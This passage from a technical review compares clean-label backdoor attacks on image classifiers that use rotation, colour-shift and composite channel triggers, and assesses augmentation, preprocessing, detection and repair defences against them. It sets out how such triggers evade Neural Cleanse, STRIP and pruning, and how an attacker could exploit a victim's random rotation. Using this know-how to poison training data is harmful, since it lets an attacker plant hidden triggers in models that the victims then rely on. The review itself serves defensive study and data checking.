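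The table compares the data, models and CIFAR-10 results of the five attacks. The success rates come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | Data needed | Models needed | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | All classes, or similar images | Trained classifier | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | Over 50% on half the classes |
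| Zeng and colleagues | Target class and public images | Surrogate | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.36%, with a stronger trigger at test time |
| Huynh and colleagues | All classes | Generator, surrogate and clean classifier | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 97.73% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, with the Narcissus trigger | Target class and public images | Feature extractor and Narcissus surrogate | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 89.65% |
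| Yang and colleagues | Target class | None | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |

### Has anyone retested the 2023 claim?

Xu and colleagues claim that their composite trigger outperforms other clean-label attacks, but none of the papers on the three later attacks in the table tests this independently. Huynh and colleagues compare COMBAT with five earlier methods, but not with the composite trigger, which appeared only a few months before COMBAT. Nguyen and colleagues try their selection method on the patch, blended, stripe and Narcissus triggers. Yang and colleagues list ten earlier clean-label attacks, but not the composite trigger. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, which also uses augmentation, compares its method with four other attacks, including WaNet and the attack of Turner and colleagues.

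An independent test would be valuable because results for the same trigger vary greatly between groups. Nguyen and colleagues report 78.28 per cent success for the BadNets patch with correct labels, using 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Huynh and colleagues report 5.49 per cent with 2,500 images, a similar network and the same target class. Differences in the patch or training settings presumably explain the gap. A group's own attack can easily look better than a rival attack if the group tests a weak version of the rival.

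The usual limit on pixel changes would also complicate such a test. Narcissus, COMBAT and Checkerboard all restrict how far any pixel value may move, often to 16 levels. Raising the contrast by 20 per cent around a middle value of 120 moves a pixel from 220 to 240, a change of 20 levels, although the photograph may still look ordinary. Enforcing the limit would therefore rule out many mild augmentations, but dropping it could let the composite trigger make larger changes than the other attacks. A fairer test would give each attack the same number of poisoned images and adjust the triggers until viewers flagged them equally often.

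## What augmentation and preprocessing do to these triggers

Defenders often alter images at random to try to destroy any trigger they contain. This is less straightforward when the trigger is an augmentation, because the defender might apply the same one. The network may learn to ignore the trigger if the range of random changes includes the trigger's setting, but if the range doesn't reach that setting, the network may learn to recognise the trigger in many altered forms.

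A defender can alter images at two stages. During training, a random change A turns the poisoned examples into (A(T(x)), t) and the clean ones into (A(x), y), which affects what the network learns. At test time the network is fixed, and the defender preprocesses each image with P before classifying it, so the prediction for an image with the trigger becomes f(P(T(x))). Preprocessing helps only if it damages the trigger more than it damages the picture.

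### Flipping and shrinking test images

A patch trigger can be very sensitive to its position. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) moved a 3-by-3 patch by two or three pixels in CIFAR-10 test images, and attack success fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. They then tried two simple kinds of preprocessing. One flips the image left to right, and the other shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size.

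The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed against a 34-layer network. The faint patch is the same square at 20 per cent opacity, and the clean-label trigger is the symmetrical pattern of Turner and colleagues. In the hardened versions, the attacker randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned images before training.

| Trigger | No preprocessing | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
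|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Faint patch | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Clean-label pattern | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| Patch, hardened | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Faint patch, hardened | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Clean-label pattern, hardened | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

Flipping does not change the clean-label pattern, which looks the same in a mirror. Flipping lowered the benign accuracy of the network with the ordinary patch from 94.1 to 93.6 per cent, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it to 91.4. Li and colleagues also tested a noise trigger, a single pattern computed to mislead an unpoisoned network on many images. Its success rate fell from 100 per cent to 0.7 after a flip and to 6.2 after shrinking.

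Changing the colours had almost no effect on how well the patches worked as triggers. Random contrast changes of up to 40 per cent left the ordinary patch at 100 per cent success. So did random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels, although it cut benign accuracy to 36.4 per cent. To stop a trigger, preprocessing has to disturb the property the network uses, which for a patch is mostly its position.

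The hardened attacks expose a weakness in this defence. When testing these attacks, Li and colleagues applied the same random flips and shrinking to the clean training images, in case the network was learning to recognise the black borders. A victim who augments the whole training set this way would produce much the same data, and could unintentionally teach the network to recognise the trigger wherever it appears. Shrinking the test images worked again only when it exceeded the four pixels used in training.

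### Ordinary augmentation during training

Augmentation can also stop a network from learning a patch. Turner and colleagues trained on their clean-label data with random flips and two-pixel crops, which are standard augmentations for CIFAR-10. The attack became essentially ineffective when the patch was in one corner. A flip moves the patch to the other side, and a crop can cut off most of its nine pixels.

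Turner and colleagues then put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged and a crop always leaves part of it visible. With this change, augmentation made the attack more successful. They suggest that augmentation makes the images more varied and their content harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger. Their adversarial perturbations also worked by making the content harder to learn, but here the difficulty comes from the victim's own augmentation.

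The attacks' very different strengths may explain why random flips defeated the one-corner pattern but hardened the patch of Li and colleagues. Li's group poisoned a quarter of the training set and used false labels, which gave the network many chances to learn each position of the patch. A clean-label attacker has far fewer poisoned images and a weaker signal from each.

Some augmentations also mix images. Mixup averages two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. According to Wu and colleagues, Borgnia and colleagues (2020) found that these methods greatly reduced the threat from patch triggers. Mixing makes the patch fainter or removes it from some poisoned images, and it weakens the patch's link to the target label. A tint or tilt changes the whole image, though, so a pasted rectangle cannot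 remove it entirely.

For most victims, ordinary augmentation does not reduce benign accuracy. Turner and colleagues' networks reached about 92 per cent benign accuracy with it and 87 per cent without it. A defender still has to determine whether extending it far enough to cover a transformation trigger would reduce accuracy too much.

### Random rotation against a rotated trigger

Rotation is the clearest case because the defender and the attacker can use the same operation. Wu and colleagues repeated their attack while the victim rotated every training image by a random angle within a fixed range. They also surveyed common training recipes and found no benchmark model that used random rotation, and no augmentation method that rotated images more than 30 degrees in either direction.

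The table gives attack success in per cent at the original trigger angle. The attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the training set with images from many classes.

| Dataset | Victim's random rotation | 15-degree trigger | 30-degree trigger | 45-degree trigger | 90-degree trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | None | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
| GTSRB | Up to 15 degrees | 1.09 | 59.54 | 82.42 | 82.23 |
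| GTSRB | Up to 30 degrees | 0.69 | 0.98 | 52.05 | 82.28 |
| GTSRB | Up to 45 degrees | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 73.61 |
| YouTube Faces | None | 56.40 | 95.30 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
| YouTube Faces | Up to 15 degrees | 33.50 | 88.20 | 98.80 | 100.00 |
| YouTube Faces | Up to 30 degrees | 2.80 | 53.10 | 95.90 | 99.80 |
| YouTube Faces | Up to 45 degrees | 1.30 | 22.50 | 58.40 | 99.50 |

On road signs, random rotation almost eliminated every trigger within its range, including those at the edge. It was less reliable on faces. With random rotation of up to 45 degrees, a 30-degree trigger still worked 22.50 per cent of the time and a 45-degree trigger worked 58.40 per cent of the time. A defender should therefore train with rotations well beyond the largest trigger angle that seems plausible.

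Rotation sometimes helped the attacker when the trigger's angle was outside the range of the victim's rotations. When the attack poisoned only stop signs, the success rate of a 90-degree trigger rose from 86.29 to 97.40 per cent after the victim added rotations of up to 30 degrees. This attack used only about ten poisoned images, so part of the rise could be chance, but tests at other angles showed a more systematic problem.

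This happens because the victim's program rotates the poisoned images too. Suppose all signs start upright, the trigger angle is β, and the victim rotates each image by a random angle between −a and a. The clean images' tilts are then spread evenly from −a to a, and the poisoned images' tilts from β − a to β + a. Where the two ranges overlap, clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, so the network does best by predicting the correct label. All images tilted beyond a carry the target label.

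If the trigger is a 30-degree rotation and training adds random rotation of up to 45 degrees either way, the poisoned images end up rotated by −15 to 75 degrees. Clean images only reach 45 degrees, so the backdoor should respond mainly to angles between 45 and 75. Wu and colleagues found this kind of shift on GTSRB. The trigger worked at least half the time between 25 and 45 degrees without random rotation, and between 65 and 80 degrees with it, where success peaked at about 60 per cent.

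With a 90-degree trigger, the poisoned images run from 45 to 135 degrees and do not overlap with the clean ones. The range of angles that activate the backdoor grew from 75–110 degrees to 60–135 degrees. An attacker who expects the victim to use random rotation could therefore poison at one angle and tilt the real sign further. A victim who tested only the original trigger angle would miss this wider range.

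Rotating training images by angles across the full 360 degrees brought attack success close to zero for every trigger angle in the classification tests. Wu and colleagues argue that this usually lowers benign accuracy, especially for road signs, because a left-pointing arrow turned upside down looks like a right-pointing one, but they give no figures for the loss. Rotation of up to 45 degrees lowered benign accuracy only slightly on GTSRB, where it never fell below 96.87 per cent.

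Object detectors are harder to protect. Random rotation of up to 45 degrees lowered the success rate of the 15-degree bottle attack only from 99.0 to 94.2 per cent, while the share of upright bottles that the poisoned detector found fell from 69.0 to 28.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that the attacker tilts only the bottle, while the victim's random rotation tilts the whole picture. The bottle therefore keeps its angle relative to the table and walls, and the detector can still use that angle as the trigger.

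Degrading the images at test time did little to stop attacks triggered by tilted signs. When Wu and colleagues compressed their photographs of a real stop sign to a JPEG quality of 10 per cent, or added heavy noise, attack success fell by at most 10 per cent. Blurring lowered it by about 30 per cent, and stronger blurring made little further difference. Flipping the images left to right might work better, because it turns a clockwise tilt into a counterclockwise one, but it would also reverse the arrows on signs.

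### Colour triggers under preprocessing

A flip cannot remove a colour shift. If T adds the same colour to every pixel of an image x and P flips the image, then P(T(x)) = T(P(x)), so the result is a flipped image with the full trigger. Shrinking the image also leaves the colour almost unchanged, except in the black border it adds.

Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and compared their colour trigger with earlier ones. They tested shrinking by two pixels, JPEG compression at 75 per cent quality, and their own run of *DeepSweep* (2021). That defence tries to repair the network by fine-tuning it on augmented images, then transforms each test image. The table gives attack success in per cent, with the benign accuracy of the colour-triggered network in the last row.

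| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | Shrinking | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.98 | 54.64 | 75.20 | 41.56 |
| Blended image | 96.03 | 53.20 | 17.25 | 16.72 |
| Faint noise | 99.86 | 15.73 | 12.21 | 9.23 |
| WaNet warp | 96.14 | 45.66 | 57.13 | 13.05 |
| Reflection | 92.47 | 86.37 | 93.51 | 44.57 |
| Instagram filter | 99.14 | 85.56 | 92.57 | 23.16 |
| Colour shift | 97.55 | 87.64 | 93.61 | 96.89 |
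| *Benign accuracy, colour shift* | 89.77 | 85.50 | 86.15 | 81.78 |

The colour shift held up best, but under DeepSweep and shrinking it was only slightly ahead of the reflection and the filter. Its main advantage was under JPEG compression, an advantage that Jiang and colleagues attribute to their search for an easily learned trigger. A simpler explanation is that JPEG preserves the average colour of each small block of pixels much better than fine detail, and a uniform shift changes that average. Compression also lowered benign accuracy by eight points and left the backdoor intact.

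Shrinking by two pixels left the BadNets patch at 75.20 per cent here, but at only 14.9 per cent in the similar test by Li and colleagues. Random crops during training might explain the difference. Li's group cropped the images before adding the patch, so the patch never moved. If the other experiment cropped them afterwards, its network would have seen the patch in several positions.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences aimed at colour. One adds a random colour shift to each test image. Its results varied widely over 50 repetitions because it worked only when the shift opposed the trigger. If a trigger changes all three colour components, a random shift opposes it in all three only one time in eight. Other shifts had little effect or strengthened the trigger, and some lowered benign accuracy.

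In the other defence, the victim varied hue and saturation by up to 30 per cent during training. The main CIFAR-10 trigger, in the LUV colour space, still succeeded 91.09 per cent of the time, compared with 97.55 per cent without it. Across six colour spaces, success ranged from 81.62 to 96.80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 80.43 to 90.17 per cent on CIFAR-100.

This protects much less well than rotation did against tilted signs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered images still have clearly different colours after the random changes. Another probable reason is that standard hue and saturation changes leave a grey pixel grey, while most uniform colour shifts tint it. Grey road surfaces and white walls therefore never take on the trigger's tint in the clean training images, however much the victim varies the hue. The victim also did not vary brightness, which the trigger can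 change.

### Faint triggers and strong augmentation

An attacker can make a trigger easier to learn by making it stronger, at the risk that someone notices it. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) measured this for an attack named D2AO. The "long-tailed" data are versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with classes of very unequal size. D2AO is not an augmentation trigger. Its attacker controls the whole training process and trains a generator that produces a different pattern G(x) for each image, then blends it in:

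T(x) = (1 − α)x + αG(x).

The supplement to the 2026 workshop version of *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* reports success rates of 19.18 per cent at α = 0.01, 82.28 per cent at 0.05 and 97.26 per cent at 0.1. No pixel can change by more than about 2.6 levels at α = 0.01, or 25.5 at α = 0.1. Doubling α to 0.2 raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

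These figures show how hard a faint trigger is to learn, not how well it survives preprocessing. Faint triggers may also survive poorly, since the faint noise trigger in the table above worked almost perfectly without a defence and hardly at all after JPEG compression. But making a trigger stronger is not enough to protect it, because the Instagram filter is far more visible than the faint noise and its success rate also fell, to 23.16 per cent. Broad changes in average colour seem to survive preprocessing better than fine detail of any strength.

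The D2AO experiments give only modest support to the claim that strong augmentation hinders attackers. The attack uses weak augmentations for poisoned images because its designers expect strong ones to interfere with learning the trigger. The table shows attack success in per cent for two target labels. The augmentation level sets both the number and strength of the operations applied to each poisoned image.

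| Augmentation level | Label 0, in the 2024 paper | Label 4, in the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.70 | 95.49 |
| 1 | 96.99 | 93.51 |
| 2 | 98.18 | 97.26 |
| 3 | 94.27 | 94.82 |
| 4 | 92.77 | 97.64 |

For the first label, success drops by about five points between levels 2 and 4. For the second, the strongest augmentation gives the best result. D2AO adds the trigger after augmenting the image, so the augmentation never distorts the trigger. A victim who augments already poisoned data alters the trigger along with the image, which could disrupt a faint pattern much more.

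### Covering a composite trigger

All these tests used a single pattern or a single kind of transformation, so they don't show how well a trigger made of different edits to the red, green and blue channels would survive augmentation or preprocessing. Xu, Liu and colleagues give no figures for this in their 2023 abstract either. Wu and colleagues suggest combining rotation with a patch or another trigger so that random rotation alone would not be enough to stop the attack, but they leave the experiment to future work.

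The results indicate that the victim would have to vary brightness, contrast and sharpness in each channel separately, so that correctly labelled images also have greenish shadows or a soft blue channel. Changing the brightness or contrast of the whole picture is unlikely to be enough, because it shifts the three channels together and mostly preserves the unusual relation between them. The tilted bottle survived rotation of the whole picture for a similar reason. Hue and saturation changes would not cover the tinted greys.

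Covering several channels takes wider ranges than covering one. Suppose that the victim shifts some property of each channel independently by up to a in either direction, and the trigger shifts it by b in n channels. By the same reasoning as for rotation, the share of poisoned images that fall outside the range of the clean ones is

1 − (1 − b / 2a)ⁿ,

as long as b is less than 2a. If a is twice b, the share is 25 per cent for one channel and 58 per cent for three. To bring it back to 25 per cent for three channels, the victim would have to make the range about 2.7 times as wide. The trigger may stop working at its original strength before then, but the images outside the range could still teach the network to respond to a stronger version.

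Changing separate channels over wide ranges could lower accuracy where colour carries information, as it does on road signs. The hue and saturation changes that Jiang and colleagues tested already lowered benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 to 2.9 points compared with a clean network trained without them. A defender would have to measure this loss for each task and class, and widen the ranges only as far as accuracy remains acceptable.

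Compression at test time might remove part of a composite trigger. JPEG files usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so compression should smear the coloured fringes created by blurring one channel but leave a broad tint almost unchanged. If the network had learned only the tint, the backdoor would survive. A proper test would be to train networks on the same composite trigger with and without separate channel augmentation, then measure attack success at the original strengths and well beyond them.

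## Detecting the poisoned data and repairing the model

Besides changing images through augmentation and preprocessing, a defender can look for the backdoor itself in the training data, the trained network, or the network's response to a test image. Researchers designed most of these detection methods for patch triggers, and each assumes something about how a backdoor behaves. Tilts and tints violate some of these assumptions nearly every time and others only in some training runs.

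### Searching for a small pattern

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, assumes that one small pattern can make the network give the target label to any image. The defender needs the network and some clean images x. For each class t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ Σ m.

The first sum is the loss over the clean images, and the second penalises large masks. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller mask than the others. An anomaly index measures how far a class's mask size lies from the median, and a value above 2 counts as a detection.

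A uniform colour change does not meet the assumption that a trigger has a small mask. To brighten a pixel from 120 to 140 by mixing in white, the mask needs a value of 20/135, or about 0.15. Over a 32-by-32 image these values add up to about 152, compared with 9 for an opaque 3-by-3 patch, so the target class would not stand out for its small mask. No fixed pattern can reproduce a rotation, because the change at each pixel depends on the picture around it.

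Neural Cleanse missed all four networks that Wu and colleagues backdoored with rotation triggers of 45 and 90 degrees. The anomaly indices were 1.01 and 1.03 for the road sign networks and 0.09 and 0.72 for the face networks, all below the detection threshold of 2. Jiang and colleagues also report an index below 2 for their colour trigger, close to that of a clean network. In the tests of BATT, Xu and colleagues visually compared the patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed. For the BadNets patch, it recovered something close to the real white square, but for rotation and translation its patterns had no recognisable meaning.

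Neural Cleanse might still catch a transformation trigger if the network learned a side effect instead of the transformation itself, such as black corners, which are a fixed pattern in a fixed place.

Heatmap methods also rely on the trigger being small. They highlight the part of the image that most influenced the prediction, and a small, unusual region suggests a patch. SentiNet, which works this way, located the BadNets patch but not the BATT triggers. Jiang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps were centred on the object whether or not the image had the colour trigger. But in their example, a second tool, LIME, showed that the network relied on the object in the clean image and on the whole picture in the triggered one. A defender could look for predictions that rely on the whole picture, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this as a detector.

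### Laying another image on top

STRIP, also from 2019, assumes that a trigger still works after the defender lays another picture over it. At test time, the defender blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and computes the average entropy of the predictions,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log pₙ(c),

where pₙ(c) is the probability of class c for the nth blend. An ordinary image gives varied and uncertain predictions, so H is high. A patched image should keep producing the target label, so H is low.

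Blending weakens a colour trigger. If x is the original image, t the colour shift and z a clean image, an equal blend gives

(x + t)/2 + z/2 = (x + z)/2 + t/2,

so only half of the shift remains. With a rotation trigger, the blend shows a tilted sign and an upright one together.

Wu and colleagues set STRIP to reject 10 per cent of clean images. Rejecting images at random at that rate would catch 10 per cent of the triggered ones. STRIP caught 9.65 per cent of road signs rotated by 45 degrees and 10.47 per cent of those rotated by 90 degrees. For faces, it caught 1.96 per cent at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees. The rotated faces tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, so a defender who flagged unusually high values might have caught some of them. Jiang and colleagues found similar entropy distributions for clean and colour-shifted images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they give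 no detection rates.

### Looking for outliers in the training data

Two methods from 2018 assume that poisoned images produce different activations inside the network than clean ones do. They need the training data and a network trained on it, but no clean reference set, so they suit someone who has received a dataset from a stranger.

Spectral Signatures takes the images with a given label, represents each one by its internal features h, and finds the direction v in which these features vary most. Each image gets the score

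sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

where h̄ is the average for the label. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, usually one and a half times as many as the expected number of poisoned images. Activation Clustering divides the images with each label into groups and removes the group that looks suspicious, typically the smaller one.

A dirty-label transformation attack could meet the assumption, because the target label then covers upright images of its own class and tilted images of other classes. Wu and colleagues tested both methods at injection rates of 0.3 per cent on road signs and 0.1 per cent on faces. The table gives the average percentage of images removed.

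| Dataset and trigger | Spectral Signatures: poisoned | Spectral Signatures: clean | Activation Clustering: poisoned | Activation Clustering: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, 45 degrees | 76.75 | 17.80 | 79.82 | 39.91 |
| Road signs, 90 degrees | 74.70 | 17.81 | 59.49 | 38.35 |
| Faces, 45 degrees | 4.00 | 15.01 | 76.00 | 13.98 |
| Faces, 90 degrees | 40.00 | 14.97 | 40.00 | 13.94 |

Spectral Signatures achieved the best results of any standard detector against rotation. On road signs, it removed about three quarters of the 118 poisoned images, and attack success fell from over 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. The fall was modest because about 30 poisoned images remained, and a rotation trigger needs few poisoned images to work.

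Activation Clustering did better when it worked. In one of the road sign tests, it removed more than 98 per cent of the poisoned images in four runs and none in the fifth, and attack success averaged about 15 per cent. (Wu and colleagues attribute these runs to the 90-degree trigger, but the averages in the table fit the 45-degree one.) But the method also removed almost 40 per cent of the clean road signs.

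A defender who does not know the target label has to remove images of every person in a face dataset, most of them clean. With ten poisoned images among 100 people, this meant removing 15 images per person, or 15 per cent of the dataset. Inspecting the flagged images instead of deleting them avoids this loss, but the defender has to look at about 1,500 faces to find the ten poisoned ones.

Wu and colleagues found that, with identical data and settings, the poisoned images formed a separate group in one training run and mixed with the clean ones in another. The difference came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The defender could therefore train several networks with different seeds and inspect any group that separates clearly in at least one of them. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and it would multiply the computation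 needed for training.

Jiang and colleagues report that Spectral Signatures failed to separate images with the colour trigger from clean ones. They scored 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each dataset, and the two histograms overlapped. They suggest this happened because a patch affects only a few neurons while a colour shift affects most of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because rotation also changes the whole image and the same method removed most of the rotated road signs. Jiang and colleagues did not remove the highest-scoring images and retrain, so their test does not show how much filtering would have weakened the attack.

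Clean labels should make filtering harder. If every poisoned image labelled "aeroplane" really shows an aeroplane, only the trigger distinguishes it from the rest of its class. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend such filters mainly against dirty-label and patch attacks.

### Repairing a trained network

A defender who has only the trained network can try to remove the backdoor. Repair methods usually need a small set of clean images but no examples of the trigger.

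Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor sits in units that clean images rarely activate. The defender removes the least active units first and, in the original method, then trains the network a little more on clean data. A unit that detects a yellow square rarely activates on clean images. However, units that respond to colour, edges or orientation also help to recognise ordinary objects, so a tint or tilt trigger may use the same units as the main task.

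The results fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer until benign accuracy had fallen by more than 8 per cent, and attack success stayed higher than benign accuracy throughout. They describe only pruning, with no further training. Xu and colleagues found that pruning stopped BATT only when they removed more than 95 per cent of the units, which also ruined benign accuracy. In a separate test, 30 epochs of fine-tuning on GTSRB barely reduced attack success.

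Fine-tuning on clean images gives the network little reason to forget a rule that those images never trigger. This also matters for neural attention distillation (NAD), a method from 2021. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data and uses it as a teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same data while its attention maps, which record where in the image it responds, are pulled towards the teacher's. If F is the set of feature maps in one layer, the attention map A is the sum of their squared values, and the student minimises

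L + β Σ ‖A_S/‖A_S‖ − A_T/‖A_T‖‖²,

where L is the ordinary training loss, S and T stand for student and teacher, and the sum runs over several layers.

Mode connectivity repair (MCR), from 2020, uses two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂. The defender trains a curve between them on clean data, for example

φ(u) = (1 − u)²θ₁ + 2u(1 − u)θ + u²θ₂,

and adjusts θ so that every network along the curve classifies clean images well. Networks near the middle often keep their accuracy but lose the backdoor, since nothing in the clean data preserves it.

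Xu and colleagues applied both methods to GTSRB networks. The table gives percentages, with benign accuracy before the slash and attack success after it.

| Trigger | Before repair | After NAD | After MCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.39 / 94.79 | 95.77 / 0.21 | 96.65 / 0.14 |
| Rotation by 16 degrees | 97.32 / 99.97 | 97.69 / 99.99 | 98.44 / 61.97 |
| Translation by 6 pixels | 96.77 / 99.92 | 97.84 / 99.99 | 98.64 / 64.48 |

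NAD removed the backdoor triggered by the patch but had no effect on those triggered by the two transformations. One likely reason is that the teacher still had the backdoor and passed it on, since fine-tuning hardly weakened BATT. Attention maps also record location, which helps less with a tilt that affects the whole sign than with a patch in the corner.

MCR lowered attack success by 38 points for rotation and 35 for translation, though the attacks would still succeed more than half the time. Benign accuracy rose by one to two points, whereas the BadNets network lost accuracy under both methods. The gain leaves room for a more aggressive repair, for instance with a higher learning rate, which might remove more of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test, nor how much clean data they gave the defender.

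Dunnett and colleagues, who were not promoting an attack, ran the largest comparison of repair methods, with 122,236 experiments covering 16 methods, eight attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. Many methods gave some protection, but their performance varied considerably with the setting, and most of the newer ones were not substantially better than two early ones. The attacks they list include WaNet's warp but no rotation or uniform colour shift, so a method that does well on average in this benchmark may not protect against either.

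### Finding the backdoor in a vision transformer

Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and represent each square as a list of numbers, called a token. The network bases its prediction on an extra token that collects information from the whole image. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) report that defences that work on convolutional networks tend to do worse on vision transformers. They looked for the backdoor in the network's internal activations.

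They took pairs of clean and triggered versions of the same images and averaged the difference between their activations h at one layer:

r = average of h(T(x)) − h(x).

If r̂ is this direction scaled to length 1, the defender can remove it from each weight matrix W that writes into the tokens:

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

The network can then no longer write along that direction. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on 33 publicly available backdoored networks whose attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The triggers included patches, a blended image, WaNet's warp and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels and so resembles an ordinary augmentation.

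Average attack success fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while benign accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 0.3 per cent. The only clear failure was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, and every other attack ended with a success rate below 5 per cent. Only 64.7 per cent of triggered images regained their correct label, partly because some triggers distort the picture.

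This is the strongest repair result for whole-image triggers, but the defender has to know the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a practical defence. The result shows that even a warp, which has no fixed pattern of pixels, can leave a simple, removable trace inside a transformer.

Their second method needs no images at all. They observed that warps and other faint triggers reach the summary token in earlier layers than patches do, probably because the network can detect them in each square separately. A backdoor of this kind may therefore leave early weights that point directly at the target class. For each class i, with output weights cᵢ, they count how many entries of |cᵢᵀW| in the first few layers exceed a threshold t. They then compute

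Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

where s_top and s_second are the two highest counts and σ is the standard deviation of all the counts except the highest. A Z above 3 marks the network as suspicious and also identifies the likely target label.

The test takes about a minute per network. It detected the warp and BPP easily, gave borderline results for SSBA (a faint trigger that differs between images), and failed on patches. Neural Cleanse has roughly the opposite strengths, so running both would cover more triggers. A uniform tint also appears in every square, so the weight test might catch it, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not try colour shifts, rotations or composite triggers. They warn that an attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily. An attacker who can only supply data would have fewer ways to do so.

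Some earlier defences on convolutional networks use the fact that adversarial perturbations tend to push clean images towards the target label. This pattern was less useful here. With the warp on CIFAR-100, at most 4.1 per cent of perturbed images moved to the target label, and similar shares moved to other classes.

### How far to trust the attackers' tests

Apart from the work on transformers and the large benchmark, these results come from researchers presenting a new attack. They chose the defences, the settings and the trigger, and had an interest in the defences failing. Neural Cleanse and STRIP were easy to defeat because both make assumptions that a whole-image trigger violates by design. Their failure confirms the reasoning about masks and blends, but is weak evidence about how defences without those assumptions would perform.

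Most of the defences date from 2018 to 2021, and Xu and colleagues left three newer ones to later work. The age of a defence may matter less than it seems, because Dunnett and colleagues found little overall improvement in newer repair methods. A more serious problem is that the attackers carefully designed or tuned their own triggers but mostly tested them against general defences in a standard form. Jiang and colleagues, however, also tested their colour trigger against two colour-based defences.

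The reporting is also uneven. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting detectors' true and false positive rates, how much computation they need, and any loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues come close by reporting the shares of poisoned and clean images removed and how the runs differed. Many of the other results are example pictures, histograms or curves. The images are mostly 32 by 32 pixels. The face test had only ten poisoned images, so a single run could change its average greatly.

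The published summaries give much less detail about defences against composite triggers. In their 2022 abstract on the channel-by-channel trigger, Xu and colleagues state that the attack is resilient to "state-of-the-art backdoor defense methods", but they name no defences and give no figures. In the 2023 abstract, Xu and colleagues claim greater resistance to defences, also without naming them.

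The 2023 attack survived weight pruning and quantisation on an edge device, but this is weaker evidence than a test against Fine-Pruning. Pruning for compression does not specifically target the units that are inactive on clean images, which might contain the backdoor. The composite trigger probably evades Neural Cleanse and STRIP for the same reasons a plain colour shift does. It is not yet known whether it evades clustering, MCR or the weight test on transformers.

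### Checking data from a third party

If a supplier presents a dataset as a copy of a public one, the most reliable check is to compare it with the original, pixel by pixel and label by label. This works for any type of trigger and would reveal every edited image, however natural it looks, and every changed label. BATT would be especially easy to catch this way because it alters the entire dataset. Abbasi and colleagues recommend keeping provenance records to guard against supply-chain tampering, but this is general advice that they did not test. For newly collected data, the recipient has to rely on records of who took, edited and labelled each image.

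Colour statistics for each class are an inference from how the triggers work, and a simple average may be too weak. Suppose that a clean-label attacker edits 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and raises red relative to green by 12 levels. The class average of red minus green rises by only 1.2 levels. If this difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 15, chosen for illustration, and the recipient has 500 trusted aeroplanes, the standard error of the comparison is

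√(15²/5,000 + 15²/500) ≈ 0.70.

The change is then only 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 trusted aeroplane images, it would be four standard errors. It makes more sense to plot all the values and look for a second peak, or to examine the most extreme images in each class.

Comparing sharpness between channels should work better against a composite trigger, though this check is also untested here. Edges in natural photographs usually appear in red, green and blue together, so the ratio of edge strength between two channels varies less than colour does. In the earlier example of a grey edge, the contrast change raised the step in red from 120 to 132, and the blur lowered the step in blue to 96. The ratio of blue to red fell from 1 to 0.73. A recipient can compute this ratio for every image and see whether the low values cluster under one label. Lenses and JPEG compression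 also soften colours, so the recipient needs to compare images from each source separately.

The road sign experiments above give some support to filtering by internal features. The recipient can train a network on the data, run Activation Clustering, and inspect the images in the suspicious group under each label. In a dirty-label attack, many of those images will visibly not match their label.

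After training, the recipient can also sweep the network through a range of transformations. For each setting s, such as an angle or a colour shift, the recipient transforms clean test images and records

q_c(s) = share of images from other classes that the network assigns to class c.

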